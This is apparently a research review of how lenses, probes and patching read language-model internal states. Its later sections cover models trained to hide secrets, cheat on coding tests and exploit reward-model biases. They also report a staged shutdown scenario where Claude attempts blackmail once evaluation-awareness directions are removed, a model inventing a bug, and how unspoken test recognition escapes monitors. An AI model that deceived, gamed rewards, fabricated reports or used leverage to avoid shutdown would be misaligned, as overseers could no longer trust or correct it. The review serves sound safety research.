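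It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the Jacobian lens. The competing probes each read the state at a single token, while VERITAS combines states from the whole chain and many layers. In *Reasoning Theater*, combining tokens raised a probe's score from 32% to 88% without any lens. An ordinary classifier trained on the same averaged states would be a fairer comparison. With Qwen3 on BonaFide, one of the five datasets, a probe on a single middle token had a slightly higher AUC than the full method (0.898 against 0.883). The lens does add words that a person can inspect. In the faithful direction, these words tend to concern the context of the question and, later, checking, while in the unfaithful direction they mostly concern explanation and reporting.

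### The limit set by sampling

However good a readout is, it can't predict a random draw. Suppose we run a model many times on the same question, and it ends with "B" in 70% of the runs and "C" in the rest. A readout that perfectly identifies the most likely answer will say "B" and be right 70% of the time. For a set of questions, the best possible accuracy is the average

ceiling = average over questions of maxₐ P(a | question)

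where P(a | question) is the share of runs that end in answer a. If the most likely answers to four questions have probabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the ceiling is 75%. A readout with 72% accuracy would then be close to perfect, whereas on questions with a ceiling of 98% the same score would be poor.

The same limit applies to first-token scoring when the model samples its replies. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how to test models for misgendering, derives the minimum rate of disagreement between answers taken from probabilities and answers taken from generated text. This minimum depends on how dominant the most likely token is. Sampling doesn't explain the mismatches in *My Answer is C*, however, because in their main tests Wang and colleagues had the models always write the most likely token.

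We can repeat runs to estimate the highest accuracy possible for a forecast made before the reasoning. In an appendix, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* gave Llama-3.1-8B 60 maths problems three times each with moderate randomness, and all three answers matched on 75% of them. The chance that three runs match is at most the probability of the most likely answer and at least the cube of that probability, so the ceiling is between about 75% and 91%, ignoring the error from using so few problems. For a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters on ProsQA, the answers matched 93% of the time, so the ceiling is between 93% and 98%.

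The highest accuracy a readout could reach rises, on average, as the model writes, because each sampled token removes some of the randomness. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) sampled many continuations from each point in a generated text and recorded their final answers. The distribution of answers sometimes changed abruptly at a single token. *Forking Fast* (2026), which seeks a way to estimate these distributions with less computation, describes long stretches in which the distribution is nearly flat, separated by sudden shifts.

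A single such token can greatly change how accurately a readout can predict the answer. Suppose 60% of runs end in "B", and at one point the model writes either "so", with a probability of 0.6, or "but", with a probability of 0.4. After "so", 95% of runs end in "B", compared with 7.5% after "but". Before that token, no forecast can be right more than 60% of the time. Just after it, the best forecast is right 94% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.925). The earlier forecast is less accurate because the model had not yet drawn the token that largely decided the answer, not because the readout was worse or had missed a hidden commitment.

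Some of the gradual improvement on GPQA in *Reasoning Theater* may therefore reflect a rise in the highest accuracy any readout could reach, since Boppana and colleagues sampled the reasoning from both models. Measuring how much would require sampling many continuations from many points in each chain, which takes a lot of compute for models of that size. Small samples would not be enough, because with 30 continuations and a true probability of 70% for an answer, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. Sampling noise that large can easily be mistaken for a real change in how likely the model is to give that answer.

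A readout can avoid the problem by predicting the whole distribution of answers. In the first example, a readout that gives "B" 70% and "C" 30% would get a perfect score on KL divergence, even though its top answer is wrong in three runs out of ten. If the model always writes the most likely token, the ceiling on accuracy disappears in principle, because the same prompt leads to the same answer every time. But that answer may still depend on hundreds of steps that the model hasn't yet computed, and a probe reading the state before those steps would have to do that computation itself.

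## Does a word in the readout show what the model represents or uses?

We can check a forecast of a model's answer by letting the model finish, but this doesn't work when a readout shows a word that the model never writes. The word's presence doesn't by itself show that the model is working with its meaning, and a word's absence doesn't by itself show that the model's state doesn't represent that meaning. The longest-running argument about what a word's presence shows concerns multilingual models, because readouts from their middle layers often show English words.

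### English words on the way to Chinese ones

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues studied Meta's three Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. About 90% of the models' training text was English, and 0.13% was Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could use the logit lens to read the probability of the Chinese word and of its English translation directly.

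In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word ("flower") nor the Chinese word (花) had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the Chinese output would have removed the English words they were looking for.

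The English words have at least three possible explanations. The model may translate "fleur" into English, work in English and translate the result into Chinese. It may instead represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language but lies closer to "flower" than to 花. The English may also come from the lens.

A toy model with two coordinates, one for the concept and one for the language, illustrates the second explanation. Let the unembedding vectors be (3, −1) for "flower" and (2, 3) for 花. A middle-layer state of (2, 0) contains the concept but nothing about language. Its logits are 6 for "flower" and 4 for 花, so the lens gives the English word about seven times the probability of the Chinese one, even though the state contains no English. If a later layer adds (0, 1), the logits become 5 and 7, and the model writes 花.

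Wendler and colleagues favour this explanation. They measured how closely a state lines up with the unembedding vectors, relative to how closely those vectors line up with each other. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, this "token energy" stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the readout switched to Chinese. Most of the state therefore did not line up with the token vectors while the lens was showing "flower". This is evidence against the claim that the model has an English word ready to write at those layers. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the model works in English in some internal form, since that form need not resemble the output tokens.

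The vocabulary may also contribute, since the detour through English seems to shrink when the model has a single token for the word it needs. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English or before it, while in the other languages English usually rose first.

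### Later evidence on the three explanations

Latin letters in a readout can spell a word from a language other than English. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite words in another script without translating them. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" in the upper layers. Together they roughly spell the Malayalam word, *kaduva*. If the model had been translating into English, the lens should have shown "tiger". Llama-3.1-8B also showed romanised pieces for all five target scripts in the study.

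Gurgurov and colleagues then intervened on the choice of script. They took the outputs of five late attention heads from runs on Hindi in Devanagari and inserted them into runs on Hindi in Latin letters. The model switched to Devanagari every time if they did this throughout the reply, and 36% of the time if they did it only for the first token. In the opposite direction, they found many heads with weak effects and no small group with strong ones. These results show which components select the script, but not whether the model needs the romanised spelling as a step. Someone could test that by removing the spelling from the upper layers and checking whether the model still writes the right Devanagari.

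The logit lens doesn't show English in every model either. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied it to CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese, and found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers, even on a science question in English. In Qwen-3 and Swallow, the lens showed many Chinese tokens. This suggests the language in the readout depends on the model's training. But the finding comes from inspecting tokens by hand, and Chinese and Japanese share many characters. The paper calls the lens suggestive rather than causal.

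The third explanation has clear support for the Jacobian lens, because researchers must choose the text used to compute its average. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same states. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the top token at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B was "London" with the English-fitted lens and 伦敦, the Chinese name for London, with the Chinese-fitted lens.

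The English and Chinese lenses often had different top tokens. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, they differed on all 80 test prompts, while two lenses made from different samples of the same language differed on 8% of prompts for English and 10% for Chinese. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses differed on 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer.

The likely reason is that the lens averages a concept's effects over the texts used to fit it. Late layers turn a concept into a word in the language of the text. If all the texts are English, the average effect of the London concept is to make "London" more likely, so the lens includes the conversion into English. According to He and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues had taken English words in the J-lens on a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was computing in English at that point. The words alone can't support that conclusion.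 But the result doesn't explain the English words that the logit lens shows in Llama-2, because that lens isn't fitted to any text.

He and colleagues also found signs that the two readings share content. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding, which let them split each token's score into contributions from a few features. When the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens, the same feature still contributed most to both tokens' scores in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. That favours the second explanation, though the largest features often differed.

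*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, November 2026) uses patching to test the order in which language and content appear. Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They took the state at the last token of the prompt from the good run and inserted it into the bad run, one layer at a time. Their main model was Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

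When the good run had English as its target, inserting its state before layer 15 did almost nothing. At layers 15 to 17, the output switched to English in 68% to 94% of cases, depending on the language pair. At layer 16, a state from a different sentence worked just as well, as did an average over many sentences, so this effect did not depend on the sentence's meaning. Content began to transfer at layer 17. In a reading-comprehension test, inserting the state from a correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while states from other questions left accuracy at about the 25% expected from guessing. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model.

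They conclude that the model first defaults to English, then adds the content, and settles the actual target language last. This order fits poorly with the idea that the English in the middle layers is a translation of the content, since the English signal appeared first, without the content. But the inserted states came from prompts that asked for English, so the first result shows where a request for English takes effect, not that a model asked for Norwegian passes through English. The evidence for an English default comes more from other comparisons. Most switches to languages other than English took effect at around layers 22 to 24 and in fewer cases, such as 12% for Norwegian and Swedish. A logit-lens reading of undisturbed runs also gave a similar order.

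On balance, the second explanation fits best, and some lenses also bias the readout towards English. None of this shows that the model uses the English word. Two edits to the middle state in the "fleur" example would test that. The first would shift the state from "flower" towards 花 without changing what the two words share. If the model writes 花 just as reliably, the English wording probably wasn't needed. The second would replace the shared part with the corresponding part for "tree". If the model then writes the Chinese word for a tree, it was using the concept.

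### What a list of words leaves out

A word can be missing from a readout because the vocabulary has no token for it, as with the number 22 in a model that splits numbers into digits. Newer models' tokenisers often split Devanagari characters into bytes, which would have made the readout illegible, so Gurgurov and colleagues used the older Llama-2-13B for their tiger example.

Relations are even harder to see in a readout. "The dog chased the man" and "The man chased the dog" could both put *dog*, *man* and *chased* at the top, and no token stands for who chased whom. A probe could test for that directly by learning to tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

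A word in the readout can leave out much of what the state contains. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens in Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" far above "insect", but both meanings of "bug" share one row in the unembedding, so its score alone doesn't distinguish them. He et al. could recover the meaning from the features behind a word's score. Using eight features per meaning, they identified the right meaning in new sentences 90% of the time over 20 ambiguous words, compared with 41% when they chose the features with shuffled labels. A classifier with access to the whole state reached 96%.

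Content that is missing from the top words may still be present in the scores. Wendler and colleagues point out that the unembedding vectors in Llama-2 span every direction of the residual stream. The largest model has 32,000 logits and a residual stream of 8,192 coordinates, so someone with all the logits could in principle solve for the normalised state exactly. Information is lost when we look at only a few of the logits.

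Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much survives at each stage. They showed models that accept images a scene of simple shapes and asked, for example, whether it contained a blue sphere, with a one-word reply. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the scene from the residual stream, from the tuned lens, or from the final logits. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

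| What the probe receives | Colour of the object asked about | Its size | Its position (nine cells) | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 11% | 2.00 |
| State at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 37% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer | 62% | 81% | 21% | 1.13 |
| Final logits of 2 tokens | 14% | 56% | 11% | 1.78 |
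| Final logits of about 70 tokens | 85% | 81% | 25% | 1.27 |
| Final logits of about 550 tokens | 85% | 87% | 35% | 0.84 |

The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", contain almost no information about the scene, but about 70 final logits are enough to recover the object's colour as well as from the best layer. The tuned-lens row, which has roughly as many values as the 70-logit row, does no better on size and worse on colour. Reading only the top word at each layer would show little more than an answer to the question.

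Recovering the colours is the least impressive result, because the question often names the colour and the probe may recover it from the question. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that probes could also recover properties that the question didn't mention, though less accurately. The question also never gave the number of other objects, so those details must come from the image.

The model doesn't necessarily use such details to answer. We could test whether the sphere's size matters for a question about its colour by finding the part of the state that carries size and swapping it between the model's states for a picture of a large blue sphere and one of a small blue sphere. If the probability of "Yes" doesn't change, the model probably didn't use the size to answer, even though we could read it from the state.

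### When no word for "false" appears

An empty readout is sometimes the main result. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to treat any statement in a marked slot of its prompt as something it already knows. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about some 1,000 mostly invented statements, with each statement in the slot before its documents. When the slot contains a new false statement, such as "New York City is the capital of Canada", the trained model often reasons from it without mentioning the prompt. The paper uses "believing" to mean only that the model behaves as if a statement were true.

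A model that only pretends to accept the statement might still represent it as false. To check for this, the researchers counted how many of the J-lens's top ten tokens were on a list of 50 English and Chinese terms such as *false*, *wrong* and *mistaken*. At the end of the slot, readings from the original model averaged 0.534 listed terms for false statements and 0.007 for true ones. Readings from the trained model averaged 0.013 for false statements and 0.010 for true ones, so the lens gave no sign that the trained model told them apart.

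This null result is more informative than most because it comes with positive controls. The method works on the original model. It also detects something in the trained models, whose readings averaged 0.31 to 0.34 when the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the slot, but at most 0.01 with the slot. Making a new lens for each trained model didn't change this pattern, so fine-tuning had not simply made the lens stop working. Training did lower the readings even without the slot, where the original model averaged 1.74.

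However, a model that plays along might represent the statement as *hypothetical* or *pretend*, and neither word is among the 15 English terms. Because the training documents always treated the statement as true, training on them could also make the model less disposed to say "false" while leaving some other trace of the falsehood in its state. The J-lens would miss that trace, even if refitted on the trained model, because it measures what a state disposes the model to say.

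Whether a model maintains a false statement when challenged is a partial check on the falsity reading. When a user objected twice, the original model maintained the statement in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%, so the model with the lower falsity reading was more persistent. Within the trained model, the reading had almost no correlation with which statements it gave up (0.03, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.26), but its readings were so close to zero that there was little variation to correlate. After further training that penalised any mention of the slot, the model gave up statements with higher readings more often (−0.37).

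We should update on the null result according to how often the lens would detect a falsehood that *this* model recognises. Suppose we initially give a 50% chance that the trained model still registers the statement as false, and the lens wrongly reports falsity 5% of the time when it does not. If the lens detects 80% of real cases, a null result lowers the probability from 50% to about 17%. If it detects only 30%, the probability is still about 42%. The controls in the original model support the higher detection rate for ordinary falsehoods, but not necessarily for falsehoods that training has taught the model to treat as true.

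An intervention could measure that rate. We could find the direction that separates false from true statements in the trained model, then add increasing amounts of it at the slot until the model starts rejecting the statement. If the lens shows *false* or *wrong* by that point, an empty reading rules out a signal of this kind strong enough to change the model's behaviour. If the readout is still empty, the lens can't detect such a signal even when it changes the model's behaviour.

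An intervention can also fail to change the output even when the model uses the information being edited. Qian and Scherrer found autoencoder features that accounted for over 90% of the direction separating closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish. Adding or removing these features at the last token did not change the language of the output, and replacing the whole state at that token changed it only 6% to 7% of the time. The model may still use the distinction, because, as they note, other token positions may carry it, or changing the output language may require editing several layers at once.

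### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

Some models do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors without writing it out. That part leaves no text to compare with the readout, so it is especially tempting to treat the decoded words as the missing chain of thought.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this with CODI, a method that trains a model to replace its written reasoning with a fixed number of vectors, in this case six. Their main model had only three layers. The task was to start from a number, then repeatedly multiply by the next input, add one and keep the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 6, 9 and 7, the states are 6, then 5 (the remainder from 6 × 9 + 1 = 55), then 36. The 5 is the intermediate step.

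The logit lens showed the intermediate step at all six vector positions, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. But activation patching had an effect at only some of them. In runs with a wrong second input, the researchers replaced one state at a time with its counterpart from a correct run. This restored up to 100% of the lost accuracy at the marker before the first vector, around 80% at the first vector and around 70% at the second in the earlier layers. It restored no accuracy at the later vectors.

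The model may still use the later vectors. Repairing the third vector leaves the wrong value in the others, which may outweigh the correction. In another test, Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to any of the six vectors or the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Allowing it to attend to just one of the first four vectors recovered most of the accuracy. The third and fourth vectors can therefore supply the intermediate step if the model has to rely on them. Neither test showed that the readable step in the fifth or sixth vector contributed much.

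On problems with four or more steps, including those with 31, only the last one or two intermediate states could be read reliably. The earlier states may be unnecessary, because some multiplications discard information about them. For example, multiplying by 25 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives 0 for every even number and 25 for every odd one, so the result preserves only whether the earlier state was even or odd. About 59% of the possible inputs discard information in this way, though usually less than 25 does. No input does so when the divisor is a prime such as 41, and in that case even the last intermediate state disappeared from the readout and accuracy dropped sharply. A step missing from the readout can therefore mean either that the model found a shorter route or that it failed to do the computation.

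*Huginn* is a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its state repeatedly through the same four blocks of layers. Two more blocks, called the coda, then turn the result into an output. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) read the model's states on short arithmetic problems both by applying the logit lens directly and by running each state through the coda first, a method they call the coda lens.

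The two lenses gave opposite results. After the fourth block, the logit lens showed words such as *unity* and *friendships*, while the coda lens showed digits for the same state. After the first block, the logit lens showed mostly digits and the coda lens showed *answer* and *clarification*. A researcher who used only one lens could have concluded that the model does its arithmetic in the first three blocks or in the fourth, depending on the lens.

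The model's design explains part of this. In normal use, the coda receives only states that have just left the fourth block. The coda lens therefore shows what the model would output if it stopped looping when applied after that block, but after the first block it runs the coda on a kind of state the coda never normally receives. The logit lens skips the coda, which is a weakness after the fourth block because the state there may need the coda's processing to become readable.

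Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results, such as the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked step by step, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7. On 67 problems that the model solved, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose early, with the final answer ahead, although in most cases the two swapped places at around the sixth loop. The main comparison used the block where each lens agreed best with the final prediction, which could favour the final answer, but the other blocks showed no clear sequence either. Extra loops also helped Huginn little on a set of school maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 3% with four loops to 5% with 32, compared with at least 25% when it wrote out its reasoning. The evidence for hidden step-by-step reasoning is therefore weak, but Lu and colleagues did no patching and don't rule it out.

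Patching could separate the possibilities if the two runs had different final steps. For example, we could insert a state from a run on 2 × 4 − 5, where the intermediate result is 8, into a run on 2 × 3 + 1, where it is 6. If the model uses the inserted 8 and then applies its own "+ 1", it will answer 9. If it answers 3, the inserted state already contained the other problem's answer. If it still answers 7, the state we replaced did not determine the answer.

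Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, ran this kind of test on small looped models that follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. In one model, they copied the state that held the current entity from one run into another. The second run then applied its own next relation to the copied entity, as expected if the model uses that state. In a second model, they replaced the state at the fifth position of a 14-step chain, longer than any in training. The logit lens showed the expected new entity at the next position in 91% of cases, and the final answer changed to the expected one in 73%.

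Liang and colleagues also found that information can remain in a state after the model can no longer use it. A relation's state changes once the model has applied that relation. When they put this later state back at the point where the model needed the relation, the model took the right step only 9% of the time, compared with 94% normally. Adding a single direction to the state, the average difference between relations' states before and after use, brought accuracy back to 94%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. The same direction worked for many different relations, so it can't have specified which relation to apply. The later state must still have contained that information. A probe could therefore correctly identify the relation in a state that the model could no longer use.

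## How well do readouts find what a model has been trained to conceal?

Researchers can test readouts on *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known hidden trait. They can measure how often a readout reveals the trait and whether it does better than asking the model. An ordinary model doesn't allow this check because there is no record of what it conceals.

Good results on a model organism may not carry over to other models. Training on a few hundred examples about one subject can push a model's states towards that subject on every prompt, and almost any readout would then find it. The hidden trait is also often something a single token can name, which a lens would find much more easily than a concealed plan.

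### Guessing a secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of the open model Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about one noun, such as "smile", but never says it. The noun doesn't appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

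The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 to every position in a reply and averaged each token's probability. They discarded the words that the model had written and took the top remaining token as the guess. Each method had ten attempts per model, and one correct guess counted as a success:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Asking plainly | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% |
| Starting the reply with words such as "My secret word is" | 15% |
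| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |

The lens did much better than asking the model, but worse than a second model that read only the hints. It scored 75% with up to fifty guesses per model, while most of the other methods had ten. The researchers chose layer 32 because the secret words often appeared there, which an auditor could learn only by practising on models with known secrets.

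Later in 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made the test harder. They trained some models to keep a secret word, others to follow a hidden instruction written in an encoded form in the prompt, and others to assume the user's gender while denying that they knew it. A small auditing model then guessed the secret from one prompt and reply, with or without extra information. For the instruction, the scores are ratings out of 100 for the closest of five guesses. The others are percentages of correct guesses:

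| Secret | Type of prompt | Reply alone | With logit-lens tokens | With a prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Ordinary | 42.1 | 84.0 | – |
| Word | Direct question | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Instruction | Ordinary | 23.7 | 18.5 | – |
| Instruction | Direct question | 13.4 | 21.4 | 95.9 |
| Gender | Ordinary | 51.8 | 68.2 | – |
| Gender | Direct question | 50.5 | 66.2 | 95.5 |

When the model was giving hints, the lens doubled the auditor's success rate. Lens tokens from the original Gemma model instead lowered it to 19.4%, so the useful information came from the secret-keeping model. But the lens hardly helped when the auditor asked for the word outright. A lens can find only what the model is representing at that moment. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the secret may not be in its state at all.

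Prefilling means starting the model's reply for it with words such as "My secret is:". This needs no access to internal states, and it revealed the instruction and the gender almost every time.

An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for the lens and similar methods on the secret word. For that draft, the researchers trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations, which biased the models' states so strongly towards the secret that reading it was unrealistically easy. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data. The first study trained its models only on the game, so its success rates of 35% and 75% may be too high for the same reason.

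### Rules that no single word can name

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten labelled fields. This kind of secret is harder to express in one word. For example, a model might say yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

They also controlled what the models say about themselves. If a model explains its rule when asked, a tool that seems to reveal the rule may add nothing to a simple question. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to give the true explanation, some to give none, and some to give a false one that names irrelevant fields. An auditing model saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of one tool, and wrote down a rule. Another model applied this rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly:

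| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| What the model says when asked why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

The logit lens made no measurable difference. The gradient method helped a little. It measures how strongly the choice between yes and no responds to small changes in each field. Relevance patching, a refinement of the gradient method, helped more.

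To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined what determines each tool's score for a field. The logit lens score was the logit of the field's name. The identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in these scores, and whether the rule used the field explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. So the lens may show *color* because the prompt mentions a car's colour, whether or not the decision depends on it. A gradient starts from the decision, so it measures something closer to whether the decision uses the field.

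A rule with several conditions and thresholds is hard for a lens to detect because no token stands for it. Zhong and colleagues still argue that failures in such a simple setting are informative, because a method that fails there is unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

That argument depends on the organisms being otherwise normal models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that many are not. They retrained 80 of the Pando models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The original models had scored about 14% lower than the base model on a test of chat quality, and retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens's ability to recover the rule tended to improve most in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most.

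Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 organisms with harmless quirks, built from a model with 1 billion parameters. The logit lens was more successful at finding the quirks of organisms that scored higher on MMLU (rank correlation 0.76). The 19 organisms share only three quirks, so they amount to fewer than 19 independent cases. The correlation also doesn't establish that greater ability makes a quirk easier to find, since gentler training could both preserve a model's abilities and leave its quirk in a form the lens can read.

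The Jacobian lens gave mixed results in the same study. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to be biased about patients' gender, age or race. Among the models with a racial bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge tended to have more bias-related words in the readout (correlation 0.49). Among those with a gender bias, the models that kept more of their chat quality tended to have fewer bias-related words (correlation −0.40).

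Tests on model organisms can therefore overstate or understate how well readouts work. Narrow training can make a secret unrealistically easy to read, while damage from training may make the logit lens perform worse than it would on an undamaged model. A failure on Pando is weaker evidence about capable models than Zhong and colleagues suggest.

### Suspicious words in Anthropic's audits

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to read two larger model organisms. Other researchers had trained one of them to cheat on coding tasks, and it went on to misbehave in other ways too. Gurnee and colleagues compared this model before any of this training, after fine-tuning on synthetic documents that describe the cheats, after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and after safety training.

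The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, made each reply start with "I", and counted words such as *fake*, *trick*, *secretly* and *hidden* among the lens's top ten. They found almost none for the first version and many for the other three, even when the request was for a function that checks credit-card numbers, which offered no test to cheat on.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a sign of deceptive intent. But the words already appeared at the second stage, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. Fine-tuning on documents about cheating could make such words more likely at the start of a coding reply, whether or not the model was going to cheat. Still, the count rose after reinforcement learning and fell somewhat after safety training, as we would expect if it partly reflected the model's disposition.

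The other organism had learned that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It exploited these biases and hid doing so. At the start of its replies, *reward* and *bias* appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens, even for the question "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word in the organism.

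This is a clear advantage for the Jacobian lens, but the researchers knew which two words to count. Most of the top tokens in their examples were ordinary ones such as *assistant* and *chat*, and an auditor would have had to notice the two that mattered. The evidence for both organisms consists of word counts and comparisons with a clean model, not ablation.

Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to test words about evaluation. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. As the model read about the affair, the lens showed *leverage* and *blackmail*, but also *fake* and *fictional*. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens suggesting the scenario was artificial, such as *scenario*, *simulation* and *mock*, at all positions in the middle layers.

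In 71% of runs without the edit, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. With the edit, which removed 28 directions, it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. If the edit had no effect, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the edited runs would be about 1 in 10,000. So those directions help to restrain the model in this scenario, though in most edited runs it still refused on ethical grounds. This comparison doesn't show whether removing 28 unrelated directions would have a similar effect.

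The same paper describes several cases from audits of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that rest on reading alone. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and invented one, the lens showed *panic* and then *fake*. When Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens showed *injection* and *fraud*, and the model left the results out of its reply. These readings are plausible, and they sometimes suggest a motive that the text does not make clear. But in another case, *hiding* appeared before the model had anything to hide. The paper attributes this to a system prompt that described tool calls as private, so a suspicious word can come from the instructions as well as from the model's intentions.

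Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens to screen for misbehaviour trained into a model. They warn, however, that a well-practised misbehaviour might run automatically, without passing through anything the lens can read.

### A marker for unspoken evaluation awareness

The blackmail experiment shows that evaluation-related directions can affect behaviour, but not that a lens can detect whether a model has recognised a particular conversation as a test. Checking that requires a label for each conversation saying whether the model recognised it as a test. Knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark isn't enough, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

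Developers want to know how often a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave better when it does. In their 2026 *system cards*, the reports published with new models, they typically measure this by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, describe these rates as only a lower bound. They cite a test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after the conversation, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

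Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, so that they would have a label for that recognition. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that do this. They then trained it on edited examples, which taught it not to mention tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

When the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional family, § appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU exam questions, 5.0% of answers to harmful requests from a safety benchmark, and 14.8% of answers in WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. When the system prompt also said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in that test, so the symbol depends on more than the format of a question. It mostly tracks recognition of test questions. It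 was more common on prompts where the original model remarks that it is answering a test question (correlation 0.42), but not where that model suspects the user of testing it (−0.09).

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from states that come before it. All their readouts came from the original model, so none could have learned what § means. For the Jacobian lens, they summed the probabilities of a list of evaluation words and averaged over the middle layers. They also tested ten linear probes and an *activation oracle*, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a state inserted into it. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

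The best position was just before the reasoning began. The table shows the AUC there for the Jacobian lens with two word lists, and for the best probe and the best version of the oracle:

| Prompts | Lens, Anthropic's words | Lens, extended list | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
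| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The lens did little better than guessing with Anthropic's word list. With the extended list, it had the highest median score of the four, but its scores ranged from 0.516 to 0.821 depending on the prompts.

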